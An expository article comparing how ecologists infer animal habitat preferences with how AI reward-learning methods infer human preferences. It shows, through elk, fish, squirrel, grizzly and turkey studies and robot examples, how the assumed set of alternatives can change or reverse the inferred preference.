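# Defining the available alternatives when inferring preferences: evidence from habitat selection and reward learning

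## Inferring preferences from choices and alternatives

Preference inference means working out what a chooser wants from what the chooser does. Ecologists track where a wild animal goes, compare those places with the places it could have gone, and treat the difference as evidence of the habitat it favours. Governments draw on such studies when they designate critical habitat for protected species. Researchers in artificial intelligence apply preference inference to people. It is hard to write down exactly what a robot should aim for, so they have the robot use a person's behaviour to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. They call this reward learning or reward inference, and inverse reinforcement learning when the behaviour is a demonstration of the task.

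A choice is informative only when compared with its alternatives. The choice has usually been recorded, but in most cases the analyst has to assume what the alternatives were.

In *Relative Selection Strength*, Avgar, Lele and colleagues (2017) studied how off-highway roads affected elk's use of land in western Colorado. They compared 5,686 satellite-collar positions from 31 female elk, recorded during the autumn hunting season, with 13,652 random points within 3 km of those roads. To choose the random points, the researchers had to decide where else an elk might have been, which the collars could not record.

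*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives a human example. A supermarket stocks two packets of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that counts both packets as options will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, likes paying more and wants fewer peanuts. All three inferences are wrong because the robot, although it observed the purchase correctly, included an option the shopper hadn't noticed.

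That list is the *choice set*. The *consideration set* is narrower and contains only the options the chooser noticed and evaluated. The cheap packet was on the shelf but not in the shopper's consideration set. Freedman and her co-authors also treat such a packet as outside the shopper's effective choice set, because the shopper had no chance to judge it.

### What ecologists mean by preference

Much of the ecological vocabulary goes back to Douglas Johnson's 1980 paper *The Comparison of Usage and Availability Measurements for Evaluating Resource Preference*, which distinguished several easily confused terms. *Abundance* is the quantity of a resource in the environment. *Availability* is how accessible the resource is to the consumer. Grass behind a deer-proof fence adds to abundance but is not available to deer. *Usage* is the quantity the consumer uses in a fixed period. *Selection* is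 the process of choosing, and usage is selective when it is disproportionate to availability.

Johnson defined *preference* as the likelihood that a consumer would choose a resource if it were offered on an equal basis with the others. Resources are almost never offered this way in the field, where an elk, for example, is unlikely to find equal amounts of ridge and roadside. *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat‐selection modeling* (Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues, 2021) still defines preference as selection "conditional on all habitat types being equally available". To infer what an animal prefers from what it used, an ecologist therefore has to correct for unequal availability, and the correction can only be as accurate as the description of what was available.

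### Two formulas

The standard correction is the use-availability model. Let x stand for the features of a place (its distance from a road, say), a(x) for the share of the available land with those features, and u(x) for the share of the animal's time spent there. Then

u(x) = w(x) · a(x) / Σ w(x′) · a(x′)

where the sum runs over every kind of place in the available domain, the area from which the analyst takes the animal's alternatives to come. (With continuous features the sum becomes an integral.) The function w(x) is the habitat-selection function, and ecologists nearly always give it an exponential form:

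w(x) = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

or w(x) = exp(βx) for short. Each β is a selection coefficient. A positive value means the animal used places with more of that feature beyond what availability alone would predict, and a negative value means it used them less.

Suppose a landscape is 10% meadow and 90% forest, and an elk spends half its time in each. The share of time it spends in meadow is five times meadow's share of the land, while the same ratio for forest is about 0.56. The elk therefore selects meadow nine times as strongly as forest. If each habitat covered half the land, matching Johnson's condition of equal availability for measuring preference, the predicted share of time in meadow would be 90%, even though the elk split its time evenly in the original landscape.

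In the Colorado data, the fitted coefficient on distance from a road was 0.428 per kilometre where the habitat suitability index was zero. Since exp(0.428) is about 1.5, a place one kilometre farther from a road was selected about 1.5 times as strongly as an otherwise identical place. This advantage shrank as the habitat improved. Avgar and colleagues also fitted a logistic form, which matched the data better and gave a much steeper relation between road distance and use, so the exponential form is used in the field partly because it is convenient.

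Reward learning has its own standard formula, the Boltzmann choice model. Let C be the choice set, c the option the person chose, θ the unknown parameters of the person's reward function, and r(c; θ) the reward of option c under those parameters. Then

P(c | θ, C) = exp(λ · r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(λ · r(c′; θ))

with the sum over every option c′ in C. The number λ, which most papers write as β, is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 the person picks at random, and as λ grows the best option wins almost every time. The robot starts with a prior belief P(θ) about what the person might want and updates it by Bayes' rule:

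P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) · P(θ)

In the peanut example, suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. The flashy packet is worth 2 units of reward more to the shopper than the cheap one under the first, and 2 units less under the second. If λ is 1 and C contains both packets, the probability of buying the flashy one is 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second, so seeing that purchase makes the robot 88% confident that the shopper likes flashy packaging. If C contains only the packet the shopper noticed, the numerator and denominator are equal. The purchase then has probability 1 whatever the shopper's tastes, so it gives the robot no information about them and its confidence stays at 50%.

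### Matching the terms

The formulas have the same anatomy.

| Part of the formula | Habitat selection | Reward inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst observes | A used place with features x | A choice c |
| Attractiveness | w(x) = exp(βx) | exp(λ · r(c; θ)) |
| What the analyst wants to learn | Selection coefficients β | Reward parameters θ |
| Which alternatives count | The available domain | The choice set C |
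| How much each one counts | Availability a(x) | One each, usually without comment |
| Normalising sum | Σ w(x′) · a(x′) | Σ exp(λ · r(c′; θ)) |

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = θx, the match is exact, with β = λθ. Each selection coefficient is then a reward weight multiplied by a rationality parameter. We cannot tell from a small coefficient on road distance alone whether an elk cares little about roads or cares a good deal but chooses erratically.

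If w is multiplied by a constant, the constant cancels, so a use-availability study can recover only relative strengths of selection. A constant added to every reward also cancels, so absolute reward levels can't be recovered from choices either.

The assumed alternatives affect the estimate through the normalising sum. For a single feature, the best-fitting β makes the model's average for that feature, taken over the available domain and weighted by w, equal the average in the places the animal used. At β = 0, the model's average is the average of the available land. The fitted coefficient is therefore positive when the used places average higher on the feature than the available land does, and negative when they average lower. The average for the used places comes from the data, while the average for the available land depends on what the analyst assumes was available.

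### Which alternatives, and how much weight

An analyst defining the available alternatives must decide which ones belong in the set and how much weight each one gets. *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* (Florko, Togunov and colleagues, 2024) represents these decisions with separate symbols, one for the geographical area available to the animal and another for the distribution of availability across it. Ecologists generally assume that this distribution is uniform, so every hectare inside the boundary counts equally.

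Giving every available unit the same weight is a strong assumption for an animal that has to walk to reach them. *Holling meets habitat selection*, a study of large herbivores, points out that a discrete choice model treats all units in the choice set as equally reachable. The researchers accepted this for their own animals because more than 25 hours passed between recorded positions, which they assumed was long enough to reach anywhere in the home range. This assumption would be much harder to defend if the positions were an hour apart.

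Sometimes the two decisions give the same result. In the made-up landscape, if half the forest is fenced off, the available land becomes 10 parts meadow to 45 parts forest, and the elk's ninefold selection for meadow falls to 4.5. If the forest stays open but each hectare of it is half as easy to reach, selection also falls to 4.5. An analyst would need a map of fences in the first case and a record of how elk move in the second. Avgar and colleagues call identifying the available units one of the major unresolved problems of the use-availability design.

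In the Boltzmann formula, the choice of set is visible, but the choice of weights is easy to miss because each option on the list counts once, which is itself a weighting. If a robot's list of possible routes contains fifty near-copies of one detour, that detour has fifty times as much weight in the sum as a route that appears once.

### Alternatives shown and alternatives assumed

How much an analyst has to assume depends on the kind of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a framework that treats many kinds of human behaviour as an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options. The framework requires both the set and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to robot behaviour so that it can be assigned a reward. When a person can switch a robot off, for instance, the options are to press the off button or do nothing. The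 grounding function maps pressing the button to the robot staying stopped for the remaining time, and doing nothing to whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can then interpret a button press as a choice of the first behaviour over the second.

In a *comparison*, the person sees two robot trajectories and picks the better one. The choice set is explicit because the researcher supplied both options. With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), direct preference optimization, which trains a model on human preferences without a separate reward model, still uses the Bradley-Terry link between choices and reward differences.

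In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task and nobody lists the alternatives. The usual assumption is that the person chose from all the trajectories they could have demonstrated. Jeon and colleagues consider this implicit set useful because it lets the robot learn from a comparison with options nobody could enumerate or display, but risky because no one observes the set and the robot may get it wrong.

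Their illustration is a small grid world with a rug and a goal. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal can teach the robot to avoid the rug, but it teaches nothing about the goal. A demonstration of a path around the rug to the goal teaches both, because the robot assumes that the alternatives included paths that never reach the goal. If the person never considered those paths, the robot wrongly infers that the person rejected them.

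Tracking data from wild animals belong with demonstrations in this respect.

### A shared ancestor

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace one line of the formulas' shared history to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on random utility. In his model, each option's value to a person has a part the analyst can model and a part only the person knows, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the probability of choosing a given option is exactly the exponential ratio above. The rationality parameter λ is one over the spread of the hidden part. In 1987 Rust extended the model to sequences of decisions, where an option's value includes what it leads to later.

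Inverse reinforcement learning came from computer science in 2000, and by 2007 researchers in that field were using the same ratio as a likelihood. In 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a model of the same form by looking for the behaviour that matches the demonstrator's average features while assuming as little else as possible. Rawat and Rust call the result "nearly isomorphic" to the economists' model.

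Ecologists also borrowed choice models from economics. Cooper and Millspaugh (1999), in *The Application of Discrete Choice Models to Wildlife Resource Selection Studies*, brought these models into the study of wildlife with an analysis of where elk in Custer State Park, South Dakota, bed down on summer days. In their model, the probability of choosing a resource depends on its own attributes and on those of every other resource available. *Environmental drivers of autumn migration departure decisions in midcontinental mallards* gives each possible departure date a utility with a Gumbel error, the same error distribution that McFadden assumed. More recently, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to animals, using it to infer the objectives of mice hunting crickets and learning a labyrinth.

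### Where the match is loose

Habitat selection and reward learning share the same algebra, but an ecologist usually scores places, while a robot learning from demonstrations usually scores whole trajectories. If an elk crosses a road to reach a meadow, some of its recorded positions are near the road, and a place-by-place analysis counts them as evidence that the elk prefers to be there. A model of the whole journey could instead explain them by the elk's preference for the meadow.

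The two fields also explain erratic choices differently. Economists following McFadden assume that the chooser knows exactly what it wants and that its choices look erratic because the analyst lacks information. Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning instead treat the variation as error by the chooser. Both interpretations use the same formula, but whether an odd choice was a mistake matters for a robot designed to help the chooser.

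The largest difference is the number of observations. The Colorado study had about 180 positions per elk, while a robot may have only one demonstration. If the only recorded purchase is the flashy packet and both packets are in the choice set, the best-fitting preference for flashiness is infinite, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite. Jeon and colleagues show how to combine many observations by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own choice set, provided the observations are independent once the reward is known. Animal tracks tend to violate this condition because an animal's position depends on where it just was. When Florko and colleagues accounted for this in the track of a single ringed seal, its apparent attraction to areas with diverse prey was no longer statistically significant.

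The difference also doesn't always run in the expected direction. A mallard makes one departure decision in an autumn, while Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips. In any case, repeated observations reduce the effect of noise far better than they reduce the error from a wrong list of alternatives. Avgar and colleagues compared all 5,686 elk positions with the same 13,652 background points. If those points had misrepresented where the elk could go, another thousand positions would have made the estimated coefficient more precise without correcting its bias.

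## How adding or removing an option reverses a conclusion

A wrong list of alternatives can turn an apparent preference into an apparent avoidance. Johnson's 1980 paper illustrates this with a fish and three foods, A, B and C. A food's *selection ratio* is its share of the diet divided by its share of the supply. Ecologists have often called a food preferred if this ratio is above 1 and avoided if it is below 1.

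| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage, A counted | 2% | 43% | 55% |
| Availability, A counted | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Selection ratio, A counted | 0.03 | 1.43 | 5.50 |
| Usage, A left out | – | 44% | 56% |
| Availability, A left out | – | 75% | 25% |
| Selection ratio, A left out | – | 0.59 | 2.24 |

The fish ate the same meals in both analyses, but B looks preferred in one and avoided in the other. The only difference is whether the analyst assumed the fish could have eaten A. Analysts are most likely to be unsure about this for foods like A that are common in the surroundings but almost absent from the diet, because the fish may have disliked them or never come across them.

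Leaving A out divides the other foods' usage by 0.98 and their availability by 0.40, so both selection ratios fall to about 41% of their original values. In general, removing an item with usage share u and availability share a multiplies every remaining ratio by (1 − a)/(1 − u). Here, any food with an original ratio between 1 and 2.45 would switch from preferred to avoided. This happens to B, whose ratio was 1.43, but C stays preferred because its ratio was far above 2.45. If the fish had eaten A exactly in proportion to its supply, removing it would not have changed the other foods' ratios.

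Both ratios shrink by the same factor, so C's selection ratio is about 3.8 times B's whether or not A is in the list. The relative conclusion that the fish selects C about 3.8 times as strongly as B therefore doesn't depend on A, but the absolute conclusion that the fish prefers B does.

Aebischer, Robertson and Kenward (1993), in *Compositional Analysis of Habitat Use From Animal Radio-Tracking Data*, attribute the problem to a constraint: the shares of time an animal spends in each habitat must add up to 100%. An animal that avoids one habitat has to spend that time in others, so it will almost always appear to prefer another. They call absolute statements about preference "dangerous" for this reason.

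### Ranks instead of percentages

Johnson's remedy was to compare ranks. For each animal, the analyst ranks the items by usage and again by availability, then subtracts the availability rank from the usage rank. The lower the result, the stronger the preference. The analyst then averages each item's results over all the animals and uses the averages to order the items by preference.

C ranks first in the fish's diet and third in supply, so it scores −2. B ranks second in both, so it scores 0. Without A, C scores −1 and B scores +1. B's score changes, but C stays two points ahead of B.

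Johnson applied the method to 12 classes of wetland and 24 mallards, 12 drakes and 12 hens, that Gilmer, Ball and colleagues had tracked by radio in forested north-central Minnesota (*Habitat use and home range of mallards breeding in Minnesota*, 1975). Open water was the questionable class, because mallards feed mostly in the shallows and the middle of a lake can fill much of a bird's mapped range while offering it little. Johnson analysed the data with and without open water and reported that ranks give comparable results whether or not a questionable item is included.

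The available area was also uncertain. Gilmer and colleagues found that hens' home ranges averaged 135 hectares before nesting and 70 during laying. If the home range defines what is available, the area available to a typical hen roughly halved within one breeding season.

Ranks give good but incomplete protection. If no ranks are tied, removing one item from a single animal's list can create or break a tie between two other items but can't reverse their order, whereas removing two items can.

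Ranks also discard the size of the differences between items. A diet of 30%, 33% and 37% ranks the same way as one of 2%, 43% and 55%. This can change which food appears most preferred. Suppose one food makes up 40% of the supply and 90% of the diet, a second 25% and 6%, and a third 35% and 4%. The first food ranks top on both lists and scores 0. The second scores −1 and so appears most preferred, although the animal eats the first at more than twice its share of the supply and the second at about a quarter of its share. The most common item can never score below zero, however heavily the animal uses it.

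### Compositional analysis and the problem of zeros

Aebischer and colleagues wanted the relative comparison without losing the sizes. They start from the use-availability formula. For any two habitats i and j, the normalising sum cancels:

ln(uᵢ/uⱼ) − ln(aᵢ/aⱼ) = ln(wᵢ/wⱼ)

For the fish's foods C and B, the left side is ln(55/43) − ln(10/30), or 1.34, which is the logarithm of 3.8, and the calculation doesn't involve A. *Compositional analysis* calculates this quantity for every pair of habitats in every animal, averages the values for each pair across animals, and ranks each habitat by how many others it beats. Johnson's method has the same structure but uses ranks instead of logarithms.

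However, zero has no logarithm, and radio-tracked animals are often never recorded in some habitats. If a habitat was available but the animal was never found there, Aebischer and colleagues assume that the animal used it too little to be detected, and replace the 0% with a small number such as 0.01%. If the habitat wasn't available, they treat the value as missing, because the animal's absence gives no information about its preference. An analyst therefore still has to decide which habitats were available before judging whether a zero is evidence of avoidance.

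Aebischer and colleagues tested the substitution on data from 13 pheasants and 17 grey squirrels. Substituting values from 0.1% down to 0.0001% made little difference to the rankings, and the habitats that swapped places did not differ significantly in use. At 1%, which was higher than some of the recorded percentages, the rankings from comparisons with the whole study area changed markedly. But the animals' true preferences were unknown, so agreement between substitutions couldn't show that the rankings were right. The researchers acknowledged this and called for simulations with known preferences.

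Bingham and Brennan (2004), in *Comparison of Type I Error Rates for Statistical Analyses of Resource Selection*, ran such simulations. When habitats that were available but unused were included, compositional analysis could produce a high rate of false positives, in which it indicated selection where the simulated animals had none. The rate rose when zeros were replaced with smaller values, and when animals were added while the number of observations per animal stayed fixed. Two other methods showed no such inflation on the same data. Including A may therefore leave the comparison between B and C unchanged, but it can distort an overall test for selection.

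### When the relative comparison changes too

After removing food A, the supply of B was still three times the supply of C. Redrawing a boundary on a map, however, usually changes the proportions of the remaining habitats relative to one another.

Aebischer and colleagues published percentages showing that squirrel 3 was in young beech and spruce plantation for 71% of its radio locations and on open ground for 24%. Its home range was 89% young plantation and 8% open ground, while the whole study area was 7% young plantation and 54% open ground. Measured against the home range, the squirrel selected open ground about 3.9 times as strongly as young plantation. Measured against the study area, it selected young plantation about 22 times as strongly as open ground. Both calculations use the same radio locations, so the habitat it selected more strongly depends on which area is treated as available.

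Open ground mattered to these squirrels because they were feeding in a wheat field beside the wood. Aebischer and colleagues therefore recommend analysing selection in stages, first the choice of a home range within the study area and then the use of places within that range. These are two of Johnson's four levels of selection. The team points out that a single comparison with the study area would have ranked open ground as little used and missed an important food source. They also note that estimating the home range differently would give different results, and they don't claim that the range is the true available domain.

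Beyer, Haydon and colleagues (2010), in *The interpretation of habitat preference metrics under use-availability designs*, reduce the problem to two habitats and one coefficient. Let r be the share of the available domain that is meadow, with forest making up the rest. Let n₁ be the number of an animal's recorded positions in meadow and n₀ the number in forest. If meadow has selection strength exp(β) and forest has 1, the model predicts that the animal will spend this share of its time in meadow:

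r · exp(β) / (r · exp(β) + 1 − r)

The best-fitting β makes the prediction equal the observed share, n₁/(n₁ + n₀). Dividing the meadow share by the forest share on each side gives r · exp(β)/(1 − r) = n₁/n₀, and so

β = log[((1 − r)/r) · (n₁/n₀)]

In an example with 50 positions, 36 are in meadow and 14 in forest. If meadow covers 20% of the available domain, β is +2.33, a strong preference for meadow. At 50% it falls to +0.94, and at 72%, the same as the share of positions in meadow, it is zero. At 90% it is −1.25, so the same 50 positions now indicate avoidance. With only two habitats, β is itself the comparison between them, and it changes because r changes the proportion of each that is available.

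### When options share a coefficient

In the fish example, B and C each had their own selection strength. Habitat-selection functions usually give every place the same coefficients and let only the features differ, which removes some of the protection against reversed conclusions.

Suppose foods A, B and C have energy scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the analyst fits a single coefficient for energy to Johnson's percentages. In the fitted model, the fish selects C 6.4 times as strongly as B when A is included, but 3.8 times as strongly when A is left out. The estimate changes because the percentages imply that the fish selects B 43 times as strongly as A but C only 3.8 times as strongly as B, and one coefficient has to cover both steps. If the two steps had been the same size, as the model assumes, removing A would not have changed the coefficient. Adding or removing a third option therefore leaves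 the relative comparison unchanged only if each option has its own weight or the model correctly describes how selection changes with energy.

### What changes when the animal's use can change

The formula from Beyer and colleagues makes β look almost arbitrary when the share of meadow runs from 20% to 90% and use stays fixed at 36 of 50 positions. Whether it is reasonable to hold use fixed depends on why the share of meadow varies.

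When an analyst redraws the boundary around data already collected, use is fixed and only the assumed r changes. The formula then gives the error caused by a wrong boundary. For example, an analyst who assumes that 90% of the available area was meadow when only 50% was will underestimate β by 2.2.

Suppose instead that animals live in different landscapes but selection strength is constant, with β at 0.94 everywhere. An animal with 20% meadow should then have about 20 of its 50 positions there, one with 50% should have 36, one with 72% about 43 and one with 90% about 48. Putting each pair into the formula gives 0.94, apart from rounding. When selection strength is constant and the domain is right, the analyst recovers the coefficient even though meadow use shifts with availability.

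Avgar and colleagues fitted a selection function to data on Colorado elk, then used it to predict how elk would use an invented landscape with a different mix of habitat quality and distances from roads. Distance from a road had a weaker effect on predicted use there, even though the selection function was the same.

So if use stayed the same across different landscapes, that would be a finding about the animal. An elk that needs a set number of hours of grazing a day might spend 72% of its time in meadow whether meadow is scarce or plentiful, and its β would fall as meadow spread. Ecologists call this change in measured selection with availability a *functional response in selection*. *Effects of large‐scale disturbance on animal space use*, a study of greater sage-grouse after a very large fire, warns that it can appear even when the pattern of use has not changed.

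### Three limits on inference

Beyer and colleagues conclude that a measured preference doesn't reveal an animal's intrinsic motivation and doesn't necessarily reflect a habitat's value to the animal. They also conclude that estimates based on different samples of availability aren't directly comparable.

The coefficients are limited as evidence of motivation partly because they measure only relative selection strength. Avgar and colleagues imagine four places with selection probabilities of 0.18, 0.90, 0.001 and 0.005. The second is five times as likely to be selected as the first, and the fourth is five times as likely as the third, but the difference within the first pair has far more effect on where the animal will be. Both pairs look the same in a study that estimates only relative strengths.

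Gerber, Setash and colleagues (2025), in *A plain language review and guidance for modeling animal habitat-selection*, explain that the fitted model's intercept largely reflects the ratio of used to available points. The analyst partly controls this ratio, so the intercept does not reliably supply the missing level. Sampling ten times as many background points changes the intercept but barely changes the coefficients. Absolute probabilities can be estimated in theory, but Gerber and colleagues consider the necessary assumptions unlikely to hold.

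The same difficulty affects maps. Avgar and colleagues point out that each predicted value measures selection strength relative to a place where every feature equals zero. Gerber and colleagues interpret values above 1 as selection and values below 1 as avoidance, but measuring elevation from the valley floor instead of from sea level can move a hillside from one side of 1 to the other without any change in the animal or the data.

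The constant-selection calculation shows that estimates can be compared in more cases than Beyer and colleagues' wording suggests. Coefficients from two landscapes are comparable if both domains are correct, the model has the right form and selection strength doesn't depend on availability. But it is hard to know whether these conditions hold. Avgar and colleagues know of no diagnostic that can confirm that the assumed availability is correct, and they say the results depend strongly on that assumption.

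Preference and value can differ even when the domain of available alternatives is correct. If a lake covers 5% of an elk's range and the elk spends 1% of its time there drinking, its selection ratio for the lake is 0.2, which counts as strong avoidance, even though the elk might die without the lake. Time spent is a poor measure of a resource's value when the animal needs only a short visit.

### The same limits for rewards

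Beyer and colleagues were writing about animals, but the algebra carries over to the Boltzmann choice model. For any two options in the choice set,

log[P(c)/P(c′)] = λ · [r(c; θ) − r(c′; θ)]

A choice is evidence about differences in reward between the options in the assumed set. It doesn't show whether any feature of the chosen option is good or bad in itself.

Suppose a person carrying a tray walks past a vase, one metre away from it. If a robot assumes that the only other path passed the vase at half a metre, it will infer that the person likes to keep away from vases, but if it assumes that the other path passed at three metres, it will infer that the person likes to be near them. As with the squirrel's radio locations, the observed behaviour is the same in both cases, and the sign of the estimated weight depends on the assumed alternative. Even if the robot has the right alternative,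 it learns only which of the two distances the person preferred, and the person might have preferred to have no vase there at all.

Adding "stay where you are" to the choice set would let the robot infer that walking past the vase was better than staying put. But the difference in value also includes whatever the person gained by delivering the tray, and the inference holds only if staying put was really an option.

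## Field studies in which a different boundary changed the result

Squirrel 3 is one animal, but ecologists have found similar reversals in apparent preference in larger studies that account for several habitat features at once. They use standard terms for the boundaries in these studies.

### Orders of selection and sampling designs

Johnson (1980) described habitat selection as a hierarchy of four orders. The first is the selection of a species' geographic range, the second is an individual's selection of a home range, the third is its use of patches within that home range, and the fourth is its selection of food within a patch. What is selected at one order defines what is available at the next. For example, a bear's home range is the outcome to be explained in a second-order study and the available land in a third-order study.

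The statistician Bryan Manly and colleagues classified studies by whether the analyst measures use and availability for each animal or for the whole population. Ciarniello, Boyce and colleagues (2007) combined this scheme with Johnson's orders in *Grizzly Bear Habitat Selection Is Scale Dependent*.

| Design | Use | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| I | Measured for the population, without identifying animals | Measured for the population |
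| II | Measured for each identified animal | Measured for the population |
| III | Measured for each identified animal | Measured for each identified animal |

In Designs I and II, every animal has the same available domain, so a bear at the northern edge of a study area counts as having had access to the southern edge. In Design III, each animal has its own domain, but the analyst still has to choose the boundary, which could be drawn around the home range or around each recorded position.

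### Grizzly bears at three extents

Ciarniello's team studied grizzlies across 18,096 km² of central-eastern British Columbia, where logged plateau meets the Rocky Mountains. Between 1998 and 2003 they located 51 radio-collared bears from the air in daylight, and kept 2,492 positions from outside the denning season. They analysed males and females separately in each landscape.

For each group they drew the available points from three extents. The widest was the whole mountain or plateau part of the study area, sampled at about two random points per square kilometre. The next was each bear's home range, defined as the smallest convex polygon containing all its positions. The last was a circle around each position, from which they drew ten random points. The circle's radius was 6 km in the mountains and 11 km on the plateau, enough to cover at least 80% of the distances bears moved between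 positions recorded no more than a week apart.

They then fitted the same exponential habitat-selection function at all three extents. In the mountains it contained four land-cover types, an index of lush vegetation called greenness, sun exposure, the risk of being killed by people, and distance to two kinds of logging road. These are some of the coefficients for mountain bears:

| | 6 km circles | Home ranges | Study area |
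|---|---|---|---|
| Males: spruce forest | −0.82 | +0.11 | +0.73 |
| Males: alpine | −0.04 | +0.72 | +1.75 |
| Males: greenness | +0.029 | +0.027 | +0.049 |
| Females: spruce forest | −1.31 | −1.77 | +1.74 |
| Females: alpine | +0.02 | −0.43 | +3.65 |
| Females: greenness | +0.031 | +0.027 | +0.043 |

The males selected spruce about twice as strongly as the land-cover types left out of the model when availability was defined by the study area, but less than half as strongly as those types when it was defined by the circles. Both coefficients are distinguishable from zero, with standard errors of 0.32 and 0.30, but the home-range coefficient is not. The males' selection for alpine land fell from nearly sixfold to undetectable.

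The male results are based on 237 positions from six bears, or about 40 per bear. Ciarniello and colleagues warn that fewer than 60 positions per bear may underestimate its home range, so one of the three boundaries was uncertain. The study-area model gave the bears equal weight but ignored which bear each position came from. Positions from one bear tend to resemble each other, so the standard errors in that model are probably too small.

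The data from females are better evidence. The team had 1,275 positions from 17 females, and the spruce coefficient reversed more sharply, from +1.74 (standard error 0.44) when positions were compared with the study area to −1.77 (0.48) when they were compared with the home ranges.

The sizes of the areas help explain the order of the coefficients. A circle with a 6 km radius covers 113 km², about a quarter of the average mountain male's home range (443 km²) but twice the average female's (57 km²). When the extents are ordered by area, which puts the home range before the circle for females, the spruce and alpine coefficients rise with each larger extent in both sexes.

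The coefficient for greenness was positive at every extent, though it was larger when availability was measured across the study area. Ciarniello and colleagues suggest that features selected at every extent are fundamental to the bears' needs and should have priority in land-use plans. Consistency is a reasonable check, but a planner who relied on it alone would neglect alpine land. Alpine land covered about 23% of the mountains and 43% of the females' home ranges, and the females used it roughly at random within those ranges. The researchers warn that a manager who saw only the home-range or circle results might leave the alpine out when choosing land for a park.

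The team also ranked six candidate models at each extent, using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra variables. For females in both landscapes, the same model ranked first at every extent. But this was the model whose spruce coefficient changed sign, so the females' inferred response to spruce still depended on the extent. For mountain males, models based on forest age ranked first at the larger extents, but a model based on terrain ranked first when availability was restricted to the circles. Plateau males had a different top model at each extent.

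### Compared with what?

A positive coefficient for spruce means that bears selected spruce more strongly than the land-cover types omitted from the model. In the mountains, the omitted types were mainly pine, with some mixed woodland and several scarcer types, and together they covered about a tenth of the land. The choice of omitted types therefore affects the sign of every land-cover coefficient. Ciarniello and colleagues note that plateau females avoided pine, which raised the coefficients of the other forest types.

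Subtracting the published coefficient for spruce from the one for alpine compares the two directly, without the withheld types. Mountain males selected alpine over spruce by a factor of 2.8 against the study area, 1.8 against their home ranges and 2.2 against the circles. For females the factors were 6.7, 3.8 and 3.8. Both sexes therefore preferred alpine to spruce under all three boundaries, but spruce's ranking against pine and the other withheld types reversed. This might happen if the withheld types were common where few bears lived but the patches within a bear's range were worth visiting.

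A manager deciding whether to protect alpine land or spruce would make the same choice under all three boundaries, but a choice between spruce and the withheld types would reverse depending on the boundary. The boundary also changed the size of the difference between alpine and spruce, and the direction of that difference might not be the same in another landscape.

### Turkeys whose needs were known

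Researchers can rarely tell which boundary gave the right answer, because they have no independent knowledge of the animal's preferences. In *Evaluation of resource selection methods with different definitions of availability*, McClean, Rumble and colleagues (1998) looked for a case with an outside standard and chose Merriam's wild turkey hens with poults (young chicks) in the Black Hills of South Dakota. Poults have narrow protein requirements, and biologists had documented which habitats meet them.

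McClean and colleagues compared six statistical methods, with habitat type as the only variable. They defined availability as the whole study area or as circles of 100, 200 or 400 metres around the poults' positions. The results varied with both the method and the definition. Only the Neu method gave results consistent with the poults' known needs under every definition. Across the methods, results generally matched those needs better when availability was defined by the study area than by the circles. The team recommends that researchers always include the study area and base its boundary on where the marked animals live.

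Circles this small can hide a strong preference. The smallest covers about 3 hectares, so if a hen takes her brood into a large meadow, most of the land around her is meadow. Suppose 80% of the hens' positions are in meadow, which makes up 70% of the land in the circles but 10% of the study area. The hens then select meadow about 1.7 times as strongly as other land when the circles define what is available, and 36 times as strongly when the study area does.

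One weakness of the outside standard is that it relies partly on other selection studies, which also had to define availability. In an earlier study in the same hills, *Habitat selection of Merriam's turkey (Meleagris gallopavo Merriami) hens with poults*, Rumble and Anderson (1993) found that hens with poults selected large meadows and rarely selected dense ponderosa pine. *Resource selection for foraging by female Merriam's wild turkeys with poults*, which followed 48 radio-tagged hens from 2001 to 2003, also reported selection for meadows. The biological basis for the standard is stronger, since poults need invertebrates, and invertebrates need the grasses and herbs that grow in open ground.

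The result also favours using the study area as the boundary when the aim is to identify habitats that can raise a brood, because that requires a comparison with land where broods don't go. This doesn't mean that a hen leading chicks on foot was choosing among all the meadows in the study area.

### Different questions or artefacts

One interpretation of these reversals is that each coefficient is correct, but for a different comparison. A bear whose home range is rich in spruce can use spruce more than expected from its supply in the region but less than expected from its supply in the home range. Ciarniello and colleagues take this view, and recommend defining availability by the study area for broad land-use planning and by the home range or circles for questions such as managing human access.

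Their predictive tests lend it some support. They fitted each model to 80% of the positions and checked whether the places it scored highly held more of the remaining 20%. For mountain females, the average rank correlation was 0.96 against the study area, 0.93 against the home ranges and 0.97 against the circles. Models with opposite signs for spruce thus predicted the withheld positions about equally well, so the researchers couldn't use predictive success to determine which domain the bears had actually faced. Greenness and the other variables may, however, account for much of that success.

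A reversal may instead be an artefact of where the analyst drew the boundary. The analyst then risks treating a coefficient as evidence of a decision the animal never made. For example, a bear's home range could contain a larger share of alpine land than the region does even if the bear never compared possible ranges. If it stayed longer in each good patch it reached, its recorded positions would cluster in good habitat, and a polygon drawn around them would contain a larger share of that habitat than the region does.

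Flammulated owls living in a burned forest had home ranges with a different proportion of severely burned forest from the burn as a whole. Ornithologists suggested that the owls were selecting habitat at the home-range scale. In a later computer simulation, owls followed rules that included no decision at that scale, but the fitted habitat-selection functions could still indicate home-range selection. Real owls may make such a decision, but the pattern isn't enough to establish that they do.

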